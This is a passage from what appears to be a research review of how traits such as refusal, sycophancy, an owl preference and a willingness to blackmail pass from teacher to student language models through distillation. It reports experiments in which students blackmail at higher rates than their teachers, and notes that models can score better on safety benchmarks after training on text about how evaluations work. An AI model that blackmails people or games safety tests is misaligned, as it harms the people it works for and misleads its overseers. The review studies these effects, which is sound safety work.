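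A third explanation is that a student infers from its training answers what kind of assistant would write them, then adopts the rest of that character. In its simplest form, this predicts that all of Gemini's traits pass on together, but distress did not pass on with the other two. The replication tested a related idea, that a student of Gemma believes it is Gemma and behaves as it expects Gemma to. After the researcher removed every training answer that contained a name such as Google or Gemma, the new student no longer identified itself as Gemma but was just as distressed. A student could still pick up a character from its teacher's style without attaching a name to it.

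The DeepMind team thinks the student picks up a readiness to role-play from its teacher, so it treats the blackmail scenario as a drama and acts its part. The replication is consistent with this. Replacing Gemma's answers to 844 prompts related to role-play with answers from a Qwen chat model cut the student's blackmail rate from 26% to 8.7%. The hypothesis would also explain how a behavior as rare as blackmail can pass through ordinary text. Mansurov and colleagues found that a teacher's broad properties survive this kind of training but its rare, conditional ones mostly don't, and a readiness to role-play is a broad property.

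This account may also explain why DeepMind's students exceeded their teachers. The released teachers were presumably trained to show restraint in such scenarios, and 10,000 general prompts may pass on the role-play without the restraint. Kutasov and colleagues make a similar argument about Claude 4, Anthropic's 2025 model family. Its safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, and they think that in situations this training did not cover, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. When they trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about well-behaved AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

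If that is right, part of the intercept for blackmail comes from science fiction in the student's pretraining text. It can't be the whole explanation, because the student trained on Olmo's answers was pretrained on the same science fiction.

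## An owl preference followed through ten generations

Every slope so far describes a single step from teacher to student. But a student can become a teacher, and Konig and colleagues ask whether small effects accumulate over several steps. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a preference for owls through ten steps. The preference faded, but far more slowly than the first step would suggest.

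### Three lineages and two measurements

The experiment extends the number-sequence procedure of Cloud and colleagues. Vo and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 questions and answers in which every answer mentioned an owl. These three teachers were the only models trained on text about owls. Each teacher then continued 30,000 number sequences. The researchers kept the replies that contained only digits and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen on them. That student generated the numbers used to train the next fresh copy, and so on to generation ten.

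The behavioral trait score comes from 20 questions that ask a model to choose an animal. Each model answered every question three times, and the score is the percentage of these 60 answers that contain "owl", "owls" or "owlet". A human rater checked 340 answers without knowing which model had written each one, and agreed with the keyword count every time.

The other measurement looks inside the model. As a model reads a question, each of its 28 layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Vo and colleagues averaged the differences between the owl teachers' activations and those of the original Qwen, which gave them a direction, v. A model's internal reading is

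reading = v · (model's activations − original Qwen's activations)

This is how far the model has moved from the original in the direction the teachers moved. For each lineage, v comes from the other two lineages' teachers, so a student can't get a high reading just by copying its own teacher's quirks.

A control lineage began with a copy of Qwen that had no owl training and ran for two generations. Its internal readings stayed close to zero. The original Qwen did not name owls in any of its 300 answers.

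| Generation | Owl answers in each lineage (%) | All three (%) | Internal reading (teachers = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 53.3, 58.3, 55.0 | 55.6 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 20.0, 18.3, 25.0 | 21.1 | 0.58 |

### The forecast that fails

At generation ten, 38 of 180 answers named owls, or about 21%. This is far more than a simple linear model predicts. A teacher that always names owls has a student that does so 55.6% of the time, and the original Qwen never does, so a line through these points has a slope of 0.556 and an intercept of zero. If the same line held at every step, the rate at generation ten would be 0.556¹⁰, or about 0.3%, which is about half an answer in 180.

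After the first step, each generation kept on average about 90% of the previous generation's rate. The share was 86% per step through generation five and 93% per step after that. Every model in these lineages has exactly one student, so the selection term of the Price equation is zero and the whole change comes from transmission. The transmission term was −44.4 points in the first step and averaged −3.8 points per step over the next nine.

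A straight line still fits poorly with an intercept added. With a slope of 0.44 and an intercept of 12%, it falls from 100% to 55.6% and then settles near 21%, but it would reach 22% by generation five, when the real rate was still about 30%. It also implies that students of a teacher that never names owls would name them 12% of the time, which is hard to believe of a model that never named them in 300 answers.

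Breeders would not have raised the slope to the tenth power, because in the standard model that Frank sets out, the loss happens only once. A parent's trait is the sum of a part that passes on and a part that does not, and the offspring on average get only the first part. Galton's couples who stood three inches above the norm had children two inches above it. In the model, the missing inch was not heritable, so if those children married among themselves, the grandchildren would also average two inches above the norm, not one and a third.

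For owls, this reasoning predicts 55.6% in every later generation. The observed 21.1% lies between that and the 0.3% predicted by applying the slope again in each generation. The internal reading is closer to the breeders' pattern, with a large loss in the first step and a small one afterward.

So a slope measured over one generation can't predict several generations without a further assumption about what carries over. The Price equation doesn't supply one because it is an identity. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* (2008) gives examples of sufficient assumptions. If a population contains only two types, the average determines the whole distribution, and one can apply the equation to later generations without further simplification. For a continuous trait, one can assume a normal distribution. For language models, the equivalent assumption is that a teacher's score alone determines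 its student's expected score, but the owl experiment shows that this is false.

### Why the steps differ

The most likely reason is that the first step differs from the later ones. The teachers learned from text about owls, and every later generation learned from numbers. Some of the changes the owl text made in the teachers probably don't affect the numbers they write. Whatever reaches generation one has already been passed on through numbers once, so it is more likely to be passed on that way again.

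The amount of training data also matters, and here it depended on the teacher. Vo and colleagues tried eight teachers that differed only in their random seed. All eight named owls in every test answer, but some wrote so much prose in reply to the number task that the filter removed nearly all their replies. The share of usable replies ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a regression of student preference on teacher preference, these teachers would all have the same value, but their students would have very different ones.

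One teacher's numbers, cut down to smaller sets, show how much this changes the slope:

| Number sequences used | Students' owl answers (%) | First-step slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1,857 | 1.7 | 0.02 |
| 4,467 | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| About 19,700 (all) | 53.3 | 0.53 |

*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* suggests that trait transfer depends on the number of different examples rather than the amount of training. In an experiment that kept the total at 60,000 training rows and varied only how many were unique, traits passed on more strongly with more unique rows.

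More data may help explain why later generations lost less of the owl preference in the lineage above, where the filter removed a third of the teacher's replies. A student with a weaker owl preference than its teacher may stick to the number format better, which would leave more sequences for the next student. This can't explain much in the lineage whose teacher had 96.5% usable replies, because the amount of data could hardly increase. That lineage still lost 42% of its owl answers in the first step and an average of 12% of the remainder in each later step.

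The number of training sequences does not fully determine how strongly a student picks up the preference. Vo and colleagues retrained one teacher with a larger set of added weights. The retrained teacher also named owls in every answer, and 4,467 of its sequences were usable after filtering. But a student trained on them in the usual way named an owl in only one of 60 answers (1.7%), compared with 15.0% for the same number of sequences from the original teacher. The retrained teacher had mentioned owls in 83% of a sample of its number replies, so perhaps the filter removed the replies that carried most of the preference, leaving those in which it was weakest.

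Ten generations are also too few to show where the decline ends. Vo and colleagues fitted two curves to the behavioral scores, one that falls toward zero and one that levels off at 23%. The second fits slightly better, although the last generation's score is already below 23%. For generation twenty, the first curve predicts 9% and the second predicts 23%.

### Silent without the system prompt

All of these scores come from tests under Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction that tells the model it is Qwen and a helpful assistant. When Vo and colleagues left the system prompt empty, students named owls in only two of 180 answers in generation one and in none of 180 in generation ten. The test could still detect the preference, because the teachers named owls in 80% of their answers. A prompt telling the models that they were ChatGPT had nearly the same effect. Generation-ten students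 named owls in three of 180 answers, while the teachers did so in 175 of 180.

Yet the internal reading stayed positive for every generation-ten student on all 20 questions, whichever prompt came first.

The students were trained only under the default prompt, so their preference may have become tied to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found the same dependence with wolves. After training on numbers under a ChatGPT prompt, students named wolves in up to 98% of their answers under that prompt, but in 1% or fewer under Qwen's prompt, which is less often than the untrained model did.

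The direction v evidently picks up something besides a preference for owls, so a positive reading does not prove that the preference is present. Vo and colleagues also ran a lineage from the teacher whose replies were only 1.5% usable, which left 444 sequences for its first student. The preference did not detectably pass on, but under the default prompt the students' readings were still 15% to 18% of their teacher's.

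An intervention by Vo and colleagues gives better evidence. They measured the shift in each generation-ten student's activations from the original Qwen's under the default prompt, then added a strong push in the same direction to the original's activations as it wrote. With an empty system prompt, the original Qwen then named owls in 18.9% of its answers. Pushing it in the direction of the control lineage's shift produced no owl answers. The students' training had therefore left something that could produce owl answers. The students themselves give none without the default prompt, possibly because their internal reading then shrinks to about 30% of its usual size, which may be too little to change an answer.

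### Which resemblance to use

The two measurements, each taken under two prompts, give four different estimates of how closely students resemble their teachers. The shares below compare students and teachers under the same prompt.

| Measurement | Generation 1 ÷ teachers | Generation 10 ÷ teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Owl answers, default prompt | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Owl answers, empty prompt | 0.01 | 0 |
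| Internal reading, default prompt | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Internal reading, empty prompt | – | 0.27 |

The Price equation can be applied to any of these measures, but the result describes only the trait measured. To describe behavior, it needs the behavioral score under the prompt that people will use. The first step's transmission term is −44.4 points for a developer who keeps the default prompt and −78.9 points for one who removes it. Using the internal reading instead would give a much smaller loss than users would see in either case.

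For forecasting, though, the internal reading may be more useful. A developer who tested generation ten only with an empty prompt would measure no owl preference, and multiplying zero by any slope predicts zero for generation eleven. But the same models name owls in a fifth of their answers under the default prompt, and they would write the next generation's numbers under that prompt too. The internal reading also declines more regularly. A curve fitted to its first seven generations predicted the next three to within 0.002. Vo and colleagues propose continuing a lineage after owls disappear from its answers, to find out whether a model that no longer names owls can still pass the preference on.

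### How far the result extends

The experiment tested one harmless and very strong preference in one base model, with one type of added weights. Each score is based on only 20 questions. At generation ten, the 95% intervals for the first, second and third lineages are about 7% to 35%, 7% to 32% and 12% to 38%.

The choice of lineages probably makes transmission look stronger than it usually is. Vo and colleagues picked one of the three teachers in advance and the other two because a large share of their replies were usable. They tried eight teachers in all, and two of them gave usable replies less than 3% of the time. If those two had passed on nothing and the other six had done as well as the three in the experiment, the first step would have kept 42% instead of 55.6%.

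### Seven traits over repeated rounds

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) followed seven other traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism and a mystical manner they call bliss. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) They trained a first model on examples of a trait, then trained each new model on its predecessor's writing. Unlike the number sequences, this writing could show the trait openly. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100.

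When every round restarted from the initial model, traits mostly faded or held steady. With enough examples, bliss lasted at least 20 rounds at roughly the same level. The kind of data did not change after the first model, and traits did not generally show one large drop followed by small ones. This fits the idea that the switch from owl text to numbers caused much of the first loss in Vo's experiment. The comparison is loose because a judge's score for a style is not on the same scale as a count of owls.

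Traits rarely grew. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as growing if, in the fourth round or later, its score was at least 15 points above the first model's. Twelve of the 270 runs in which the models wrote free-standing documents met this standard. In chat training, a model that started from 24 examples of superstitious optimism became more superstitious when each round used 30 or 40 new examples, while one that started from 26 examples lost the trait almost completely by round six.

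A curve with a threshold could produce both outcomes, but a single straight line with a slope below 1 could not, because applying it repeatedly leads to the same end point from any start. However, much of the growth was probably luck. Roe and colleagues repeated several of the growing chat runs with new random seeds. Only 43 of 170 repeats grew when they kept the same first model, and only 1 of 170 grew when they retrained that model too. Growth also tended to ruin the writing, and the most superstitious model ended up producing almost nothing but lucky emojis.

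Preference training was the exception. Roe and colleagues used DPO with the latest model's answers as preferred and the initial model's as rejected, and carried the trained weights over to the next round. Bliss and superstitious optimism then grew reliably across a wide range of settings, while the answers stayed mostly coherent. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly at all. Growth was not sustained when each round restarted from the initial model. Carrying the weights over was not enough by itself, since doing so with ordinary imitation of documents produced no significant growth in one test.

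The sycophancy experiment suggests why. A student that learns from the contrast between two sets of answers can become more extreme than either set. If the next round starts from that student and the contrast still points the same way, the behavior shifts further. A forecast for such a lineage has to add up these shifts, because multiplying the first model's score by a slope below 1 would predict decline in a trait that is growing.

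## How the test and the grader change the slope

When the system prompt was empty, the owl preference disappeared from students' answers but not from their teachers', so the measured resemblance depended on the system prompt. Tests of refusal or sycophancy have flaws that are harder to notice, and these can make the slope too flat or too steep.

### Independent and shared errors

Let T be a teacher's true trait score and S its student's, meaning the scores that endless prompts and a perfect grader would give. A real test gives T + u and S + v instead, where u and v are errors. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the regression gives

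estimated slope = (b Var T + Cov(u, v)) / (Var T + Var u)

where b is the true slope. Errors in students' scores affect the slope only if they go along with errors in their teachers' scores. Otherwise they scatter the points without tilting the line.

When the errors are independent, the covariance is zero and the estimate is b multiplied by

reliability = Var T / (Var T + Var u)

which is the share of the variance in teachers' measured scores that reflects real differences between teachers. Suppose that teachers refuse about half of all requests and the test has 100 of them. The standard error of one score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. If the teachers' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability is 100/125 = 0.8, and a true slope of 0.5 comes out as 0.4. With 400 requests it comes out as 0.47.

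Konig and colleagues' refusal test also had 100 requests, but noise hardly matters because their Qwen teachers' compliance ranged from 4% to 92%. The reliability is about 0.99, so correcting for noise would raise the slope of 0.53 by less than 0.01. In contrast, the HarmBench scores of Tang and Yen's three Qwen teachers differ by less than noise alone would produce on 200 requests, so their reliability could be zero.

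Suppose that the errors of teacher and student each have a standard deviation of 5 points and a correlation of 0.5. The covariance is 12.5, and the estimated slope is (50 + 12.5)/125 = 0.5, which happens to be correct. With a correlation of 0.9, it would be 0.58. If distillation passed on nothing, a correlation of 0.5 would still produce an estimated slope of 0.1. In general, the estimate is too high whenever Cov(u, v) is greater than b Var u.

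An error that is the same for every model does not affect the slope. If the requests happen to be unusually alarming and every model refuses five percentage points more often, all the data points shift by the same amount. The harmful errors are those that teachers share with their own students more than with other teachers' students.

### Where shared errors come from

Experimenters usually give teacher and student the same prompts. If both react oddly to some of them, such as by treating a question about killing a computer process as violent, those prompts raise both scores. Related models seem to share such quirks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. After controlling for features such as size and accuracy, pairs from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often than other pairs did, by 6.6 percentage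 points in a collection of 349 models and by 2.2 points in another of 71.

A grader can also favor students trained on its own answers or those of a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained students on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge which student gave better answers. For GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral students, the favoritism score was 23.6%, which means that two evenly matched students would each win about 62% of comparisons when their own teacher was the judge and 38% when the other teacher was. There was almost no favoritism between GPT-4o and Llama. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when they came from older series, but was still about 20% when the judge was the teacher's own teacher.

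In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge one another's answers, but never their own. Each family's judge favored that family more than the other judges did, by between 3.4 points (Llama) and 8.4 points (Gemma). Comparing how often a judge prefers its own family with how often it prefers the others gave a misleading result. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased (16 points) and Yi not at all, but only because Qwen's answers were better. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to the judge, which statistically accounted for much of the favoritism. A grader that favors the teacher may therefore also favor a student that has picked up the teacher's style.

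Suppose the true slope is 0.5, a quarter of the teachers come from the grader's family, and the grader adds 6.7 points (the average in that study) to the scores of those teachers and their students. With no other errors, the estimated slope is 0.54 if the teachers' true standard deviation is 10 points, and 0.63 if it is 5. These figures may overstate the problem for refusal, since Li and colleagues found the least favoritism on questions with definite answers.

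A grader that looks for anything objectionable in a reply is more likely to flag a long one. If every hundred words carry a 2% chance of a sentence that the grader flags, it will flag 6% of 300-word replies and 11% of 600-word ones. A wordy teacher with wordy students would then seem to have passed on objectionable behavior. But length does not always explain a resemblance, since controlling for it did not reduce the favoritism that Awuni and colleagues measured.

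Length limits can cause a different kind of error, which affects only the students and depends on which teacher they had. When Blank and colleagues cut off replies on the full MMLU exam after 16 tokens, the three wordy students that preferred Qwen3-0.6B's answers failed to name an option in 11% to 43% of their replies, although Qwen3-0.6B itself always named one. To account for this error, the formula above needs an extra term, Cov(T, v), in the numerator.

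The last source of shared error is training data that contains the test. Liu and colleagues' teachers, for example, differed about twice as much on the opinion questions they had trained on as on others. A teacher and student built on newer base models might both look safer than they are because more of a public benchmark was on the web when those models were trained. Removing the questions from the training data may not be enough. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, cite an experiment in which models scored better on safety benchmarks after training on documents about how such evaluations work.

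### The same test, a different trait

Psychologists call a test measurement invariant if two people with the same level of a trait have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing against giving AI models tests made for humans, treats invariance as a necessary condition for comparing groups. Here the groups are teachers and students. Suppose that the test multiplies true scores by λ_T in teachers and λ_S in students, and adds a constant in each group. Apart from noise,

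estimated slope = b × λ_S / λ_T

If the two multipliers are equal, the slope is correct even when the constants differ. Different constants do make the transmission term wrong, because it is calculated by subtracting teachers' scores from students' scores. For example, if a test adds five points to students' scores only, the transmission term will be five points too high.

Sycophancy tests probably fail this condition in several ways. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreeing with a user's false claim from praising the user. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which measures how sycophantic chatbots seem to people, found uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement to be three separate factors. Blank and colleagues found that their own test was narrow when they tried different system prompts on the student model. Telling the model to yield to social pressure raised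 the rate at which it abandoned correct answers from 22.6% to 38.6%, but telling it that it was extremely sycophantic and always agreed with the user raised the rate by less than one point.

These behaviors may also be more separate in some models than in others. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to detect whether the model was giving in about a fact, then tested the classifier on conversations about opinions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.98 on facts and 0.91 on opinions for Gemma-3-12B, but 0.91 and 0.61 for Llama-3.1-8B. If a Gemma model taught a Llama model, a test about facts might measure general sycophancy in the teacher but only sycophancy about facts in the student.

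Teachers also tend to know more than their students. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) counts a model as truly sycophantic only when it gives up an answer it had right, and calls other cases of giving in "uninformed deference". Blank and colleagues avoid uninformed deference by using questions that every model got right, but this skews their test toward easy factual questions.

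A low sycophancy score can mean that a model is reluctant to change its answer for any reason. In Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%, even though half of the suggestions were correct. A student that inherited Opus 5's reluctance to change any answer would appear to have inherited resistance to flattery or pressure.

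The format of a test can reverse a comparison between two models. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same questions with and without answer options. With options, GPT-5.2 resisted the user's opinion in 57% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 42%. Without them, GPT-5.2 resisted in 60% and Opus 4.6 in 75%. If one of these models had taught the other, the student would have seemed 15 percentage points more sycophantic than its teacher in one format and 15 points less in the other. Part of the shift may come from scoring, since a program read the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones.

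Tests of agents have similar problems. Karamchandani and colleagues found that changing only the names of tools shifted attack success rates by about 4 to 13 points on two security benchmarks and hardly at all on a third. In *Mind the GAP: Text Safety Does Not Transfer to Tool-Call Safety in LLM Agents* (2026), six models avoided forbidden tools in 21% to 80% of interactions, but the range narrowed to 11–24% among interactions in which a model used any tool. Most of the apparent variation in safety came from how often the models used tools at all, and a student could inherit its teacher's rate of tool use without becoming any more cautious.

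### One regression with two sets of objections

The result of the sycophancy regression can depend heavily on how the objections are worded. Besides the eleven objections in their main test, Blank and colleagues tried six that named a specific wrong answer, such as "But isn't the answer C?" They note that these six raised every model's rate but mostly preserved the models' order, and that their conclusions rest on relative sycophancy. However, repeating the regression with the new scores for both teachers and students, a calculation they do not report, gives a very different result.

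| | Original objections | Objections naming a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (%) | 0.6 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-32B (%) | 13.6 | 54.0 |
| Student model before preference training (%) | 12.5 | 97.5 |
| Range of the 16 students (%) | 0.2 to 38.1 | 44.3 to 98.8 |
| Coefficient of the log ratio (standard error) | 6.4 (0.9) | −7.7 (14.5) |
| R² | 0.77 | 0.02 |

On the new test, the teachers' scores no longer predict the students' scores. One reason is that Qwen3-0.6B, the least sycophantic Qwen teacher on the original test, is the most sycophantic on the new one, while the students that preferred its answers are still the least sycophantic students. The teachers' original scores predict the students' new scores much better, with an R² of 0.47. So the students picked up something that affects both tests, but the new objections do not measure it well in the teachers. Perhaps Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest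 model, ignores vague objections and copies any letter it sees.

### Floors and ceilings

The other reason is that 13 of the 16 students gave in to between 94% and 99% of the new objections. Students that close to the maximum have little room to differ, which is called a ceiling effect. A floor effect is the same problem near zero. When teachers are near either limit, their scores become less reliable. On a benchmark of social bias, Gringras's five models ranged from 90.0% to 96.7% with answer options and from 97.5% to 100% without them, and the second range is a difference of three answers out of 120.

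The log-odds (logit) scale used earlier for refusals stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so going from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 units and going from 90% to 97% adds 1.3. It also stretches the noise, so on a 100-prompt test the standard error in log-odds is 0.2 at a rate of 50% and about 0.6 at 97%.

Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds. The usual fix is to add half a reply to each count, but the result then depends on the number of prompts. A model that never refuses scores −5.3 on a test of 100 prompts and −7.6 on a test of 1,000. Log-odds also can't recover differences that the test didn't detect. The R² for the new objections is still below 0.01 when both teachers' and students' scores are converted to log-odds.

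A slope in log-odds also can't go directly into the Price equation if the trait of interest is a percentage. A forecaster has to convert each student's predicted score back to a percentage before averaging, because the average of the log-odds is not the log-odds of the average percentage.

### Consistent answers that do not reflect the trait

A test can be very reliable and still measure the wrong thing. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 56 models. They describe each answer as the sum of a trait, a response bias (a tendency to choose high or low numbers whatever the question) and noise. To separate the trait from the bias, they compared statements such as "I worry about things" with reversed ones such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first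 and disagrees with the second, while someone biased toward high numbers agrees with both.

Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between humans. On a questionnaire without reversed statements, this bias makes a model's answers consistent, so the test looks reliable. If students inherit the bias, the slope describes an inherited habit of answering. Some of Liu and colleagues' students, for example, may have inherited a preference for certain option numbers.

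In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) found that changing the task instruction or the option symbols altered the answers of most of 13 small models more than rewording the question did. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality stayed fairly stable after small changes of wording but did not reflect how the models behaved in other tasks.

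### Remedies and their limits

An experimenter can give a random half of the prompts to the teachers and the other half to the students, so that odd reactions to particular prompts no longer affect both scores. However, this makes the scores noisier. In the example with 100 prompts, each model would answer only 50, reliability would fall from 0.8 to 0.67, and a true slope of 0.5 would be measured as 0.33. Writing new prompts for the students avoids this loss. Neither method helps with errors that come from the format or the grader.

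The grader should be unrelated to the teachers, the students and their base models, which is difficult to ensure when developers don't disclose their training data. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude graders favored their own families but Llama and Mistral graders did not. Li and colleagues also tried to correct a biased grader, measuring the gap between its rate of mistakes in favor of its own students and its rate of mistakes against them. A debiasing prompt left the gap at about 18 points, while adjusting the scores with a separate set of answers reduced it to 7.3.

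Pooling graders works only if they make different mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models was right less often than the best single model (84.3% against 90.5%). Using one grader for all the teachers and another for all the students makes the errors in the two sets of scores more independent, but if one grader is stricter, the difference shifts the intercept and the transmission term.

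Noise is easier to correct. If each teacher takes two tests with separate prompts, the correlation between the two sets of scores estimates the reliability of one test. Dividing the slope by it undoes the flattening, so that 0.4 / 0.8 gives back 0.5. But when errors are shared, the corrected slope is

b + Cov(u, v) / Var T

In the earlier example with a covariance of 12.5, the uncorrected slope of 0.5 happened to be right, and the correction would raise it to 0.625. Experimenters should therefore deal with shared errors before applying the correction. The reliability estimate may also be too uncertain to use. Gringras estimated reliability at 0.25 for a single safety score combining four benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. Dividing a slope by 0.25 would quadruple it, but dividing by 0.88 would raise it by only 14%.

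Using several tests of one trait is the best protection against the quirks of any single test. If the slope is similar on multiple-choice questions and in open conversation, with different graders, neither the format nor a grader's favoritism is likely to have produced it. Slopes that differ between tests are harder to interpret, because a test on which the teachers barely differ, like Tang and Yen's tests of harmful requests, can't show whether the trait passed from teacher to student. Reporting a separate slope for each test, along with the spread of the teachers' scores, is therefore better than averaging the tests into one safety score.

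## Measuring many pairs: released models and purpose-trained grids

Most of the slopes so far were estimated from fewer than ten teachers, and a better test can't make up for having so few. Developers have already released many students with known teachers, and testing those costs far less than training new ones. But released families tend to have one teacher and several students, and a regression needs many teachers.

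### One teacher and six students

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and six smaller students, four built on Qwen models and two on Llama models. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) report in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that the two students they studied were trained to imitate about 800,000 samples of R1's writing, without reinforcement learning.

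In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at China Unicom tested the students and their bases on a Chinese safety benchmark. The table shows their results. Accuracy is the percentage of multiple-choice questions about recognizing risky content that a model answered correctly. Refusal is the percentage of risky questions that it declined.

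| Base model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, student | Refusal, base | Refusal, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 51.5 | 54.4 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 70.0 | 66.5 | 64.2 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.2 | 76.5 | 60.7 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.6 | 81.9 | 63.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.7 | 82.1 | 63.7 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.4 | 82.6 | 52.5 | 55.1 |

R1 itself scores 71.4% for accuracy and 67.6% for refusal, figures calculated from the paper's averages over the six students and over all seven R1 models.

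These numbers can't determine a slope because all six students have the same teacher. On a plot, their points form a single vertical column, and any line through the middle of the column fits equally well.

The table shows how much of a base model's behavior remains after distillation. In a new calculation, regressing the students' scores on those of their own bases gives a slope of 0.69 for accuracy and 0.49 for refusal. Students whose bases differed by ten points in refusal rate therefore differed by about five points on average. The refusal slope is rough because the percentages imply a test of only 463 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

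On average, the students' refusal rate was no closer to R1's than their base models' rate was. The students refused 59.4% of the questions, compared with 60.7% for the base models and 67.6% for R1. One reason may be that some of R1's refusals come from a late stage of reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company trained a safety reward model for this stage on 106,000 prompts with replies labeled safe or unsafe. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no record of similar training for the students.

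Even the "before" scores are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of the base models, but Yamaguchi and colleagues say that the Llama-8B and Qwen-7B students started from versions without instruction tuning. If so, two rows of the table compare a student with the instruction-tuned version of its base model instead of the model it started from.

Tests in English gave different results for the 70B student. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the percentage of safe responses from the base model, the student and the teacher.

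| Test | Llama 3.3 (base) | Student | R1 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety policies | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Spear phishing | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On the first and third tests, the student is less safe than both its base and its teacher. No blend of the two could produce that, so something other than R1's own tendencies must have lowered the scores. Zhou and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have accidentally damaged Llama 3.3's existing safety training. A control student would show whether fine-tuning itself caused the drop, but outsiders usually can't train a matching one. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* that the original distillation data are often unavailable.

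Some evidence suggests that R1's students resemble one another across base families. Yamaguchi and colleagues fixed the first sentence of a student's reasoning about a request for help with identity theft, then let the student continue 15 times. The Llama-8B student always refused when the sentence was about how "someone is asking me" how to do it, and nearly always complied when it was about how "I'm trying to figure out" how someone might do it. The Qwen-7B student reacted to the same sentences in much the same way. Both may have learned this from R1, but we could be sure only if students of another teacher reacted differently.

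Other public families also have several students of a single teacher. Shubham and colleagues used three students of one GPT-2 teacher and three of one Qwen teacher. Combining these with R1's six would give twelve students but only three teachers, from three developers with three training recipes.

### One pair of coding agents

In *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026), there is one teacher and one student. The teacher is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the student is SWE-agent-LM-32B, a Qwen model trained on records of Claude fixing software bugs. Oderinwale reduced each agent's work to a sequence of actions, such as searching the code, editing a file or running a test, and compared how often ten agents used each action or common series of actions. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

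JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − H(p)/2 − H(q)/2

Here p and q are two agents' action frequencies, and H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the frequencies are spread across actions. The divergence is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the agents have no actions in common.

The teacher and student are 0.25 apart, closer than any other pair among the ten agents. Models from different generations of one family are 0.518 apart, and the same model differs by 0.533 between two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools). The student also shares its teacher's most distinctive habit, creating a new file and immediately running a test.

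Both agents ran in the same scaffold, which must explain some of the resemblance but probably not all of it, because five other agents used that scaffold too and were less alike. A bigger problem is that the comparison includes neither the Qwen model before training nor a Qwen model trained on another agent's work, so it can't rule out that the student would have learned the same habits from any competent bug-fixing agent.

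A second teacher and student would help. If d is the divergence between a teacher T and a student S, then

inherited part = ½ [d(T₁, S₂) + d(T₂, S₁) − d(T₁, S₁) − d(T₂, S₂)]

The inherited part of the resemblance is how much closer students are to their own teachers than to each other's. Suppose Claude's student is at a distance of 0.42 from GPT-4o, and a second student, trained on GPT-4o's work, is 0.40 from GPT-4o and 0.27 from Claude. The inherited part would then be only 0.02, and nearly all of the resemblance between Claude and its student would be general similarity.

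### Family trees on Hugging Face

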